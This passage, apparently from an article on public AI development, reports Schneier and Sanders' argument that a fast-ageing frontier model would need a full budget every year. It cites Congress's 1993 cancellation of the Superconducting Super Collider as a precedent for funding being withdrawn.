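Schneier and Sanders also point out that frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. A public developer would therefore need its full budget every year, and legislators could withdraw it. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion and digging more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.
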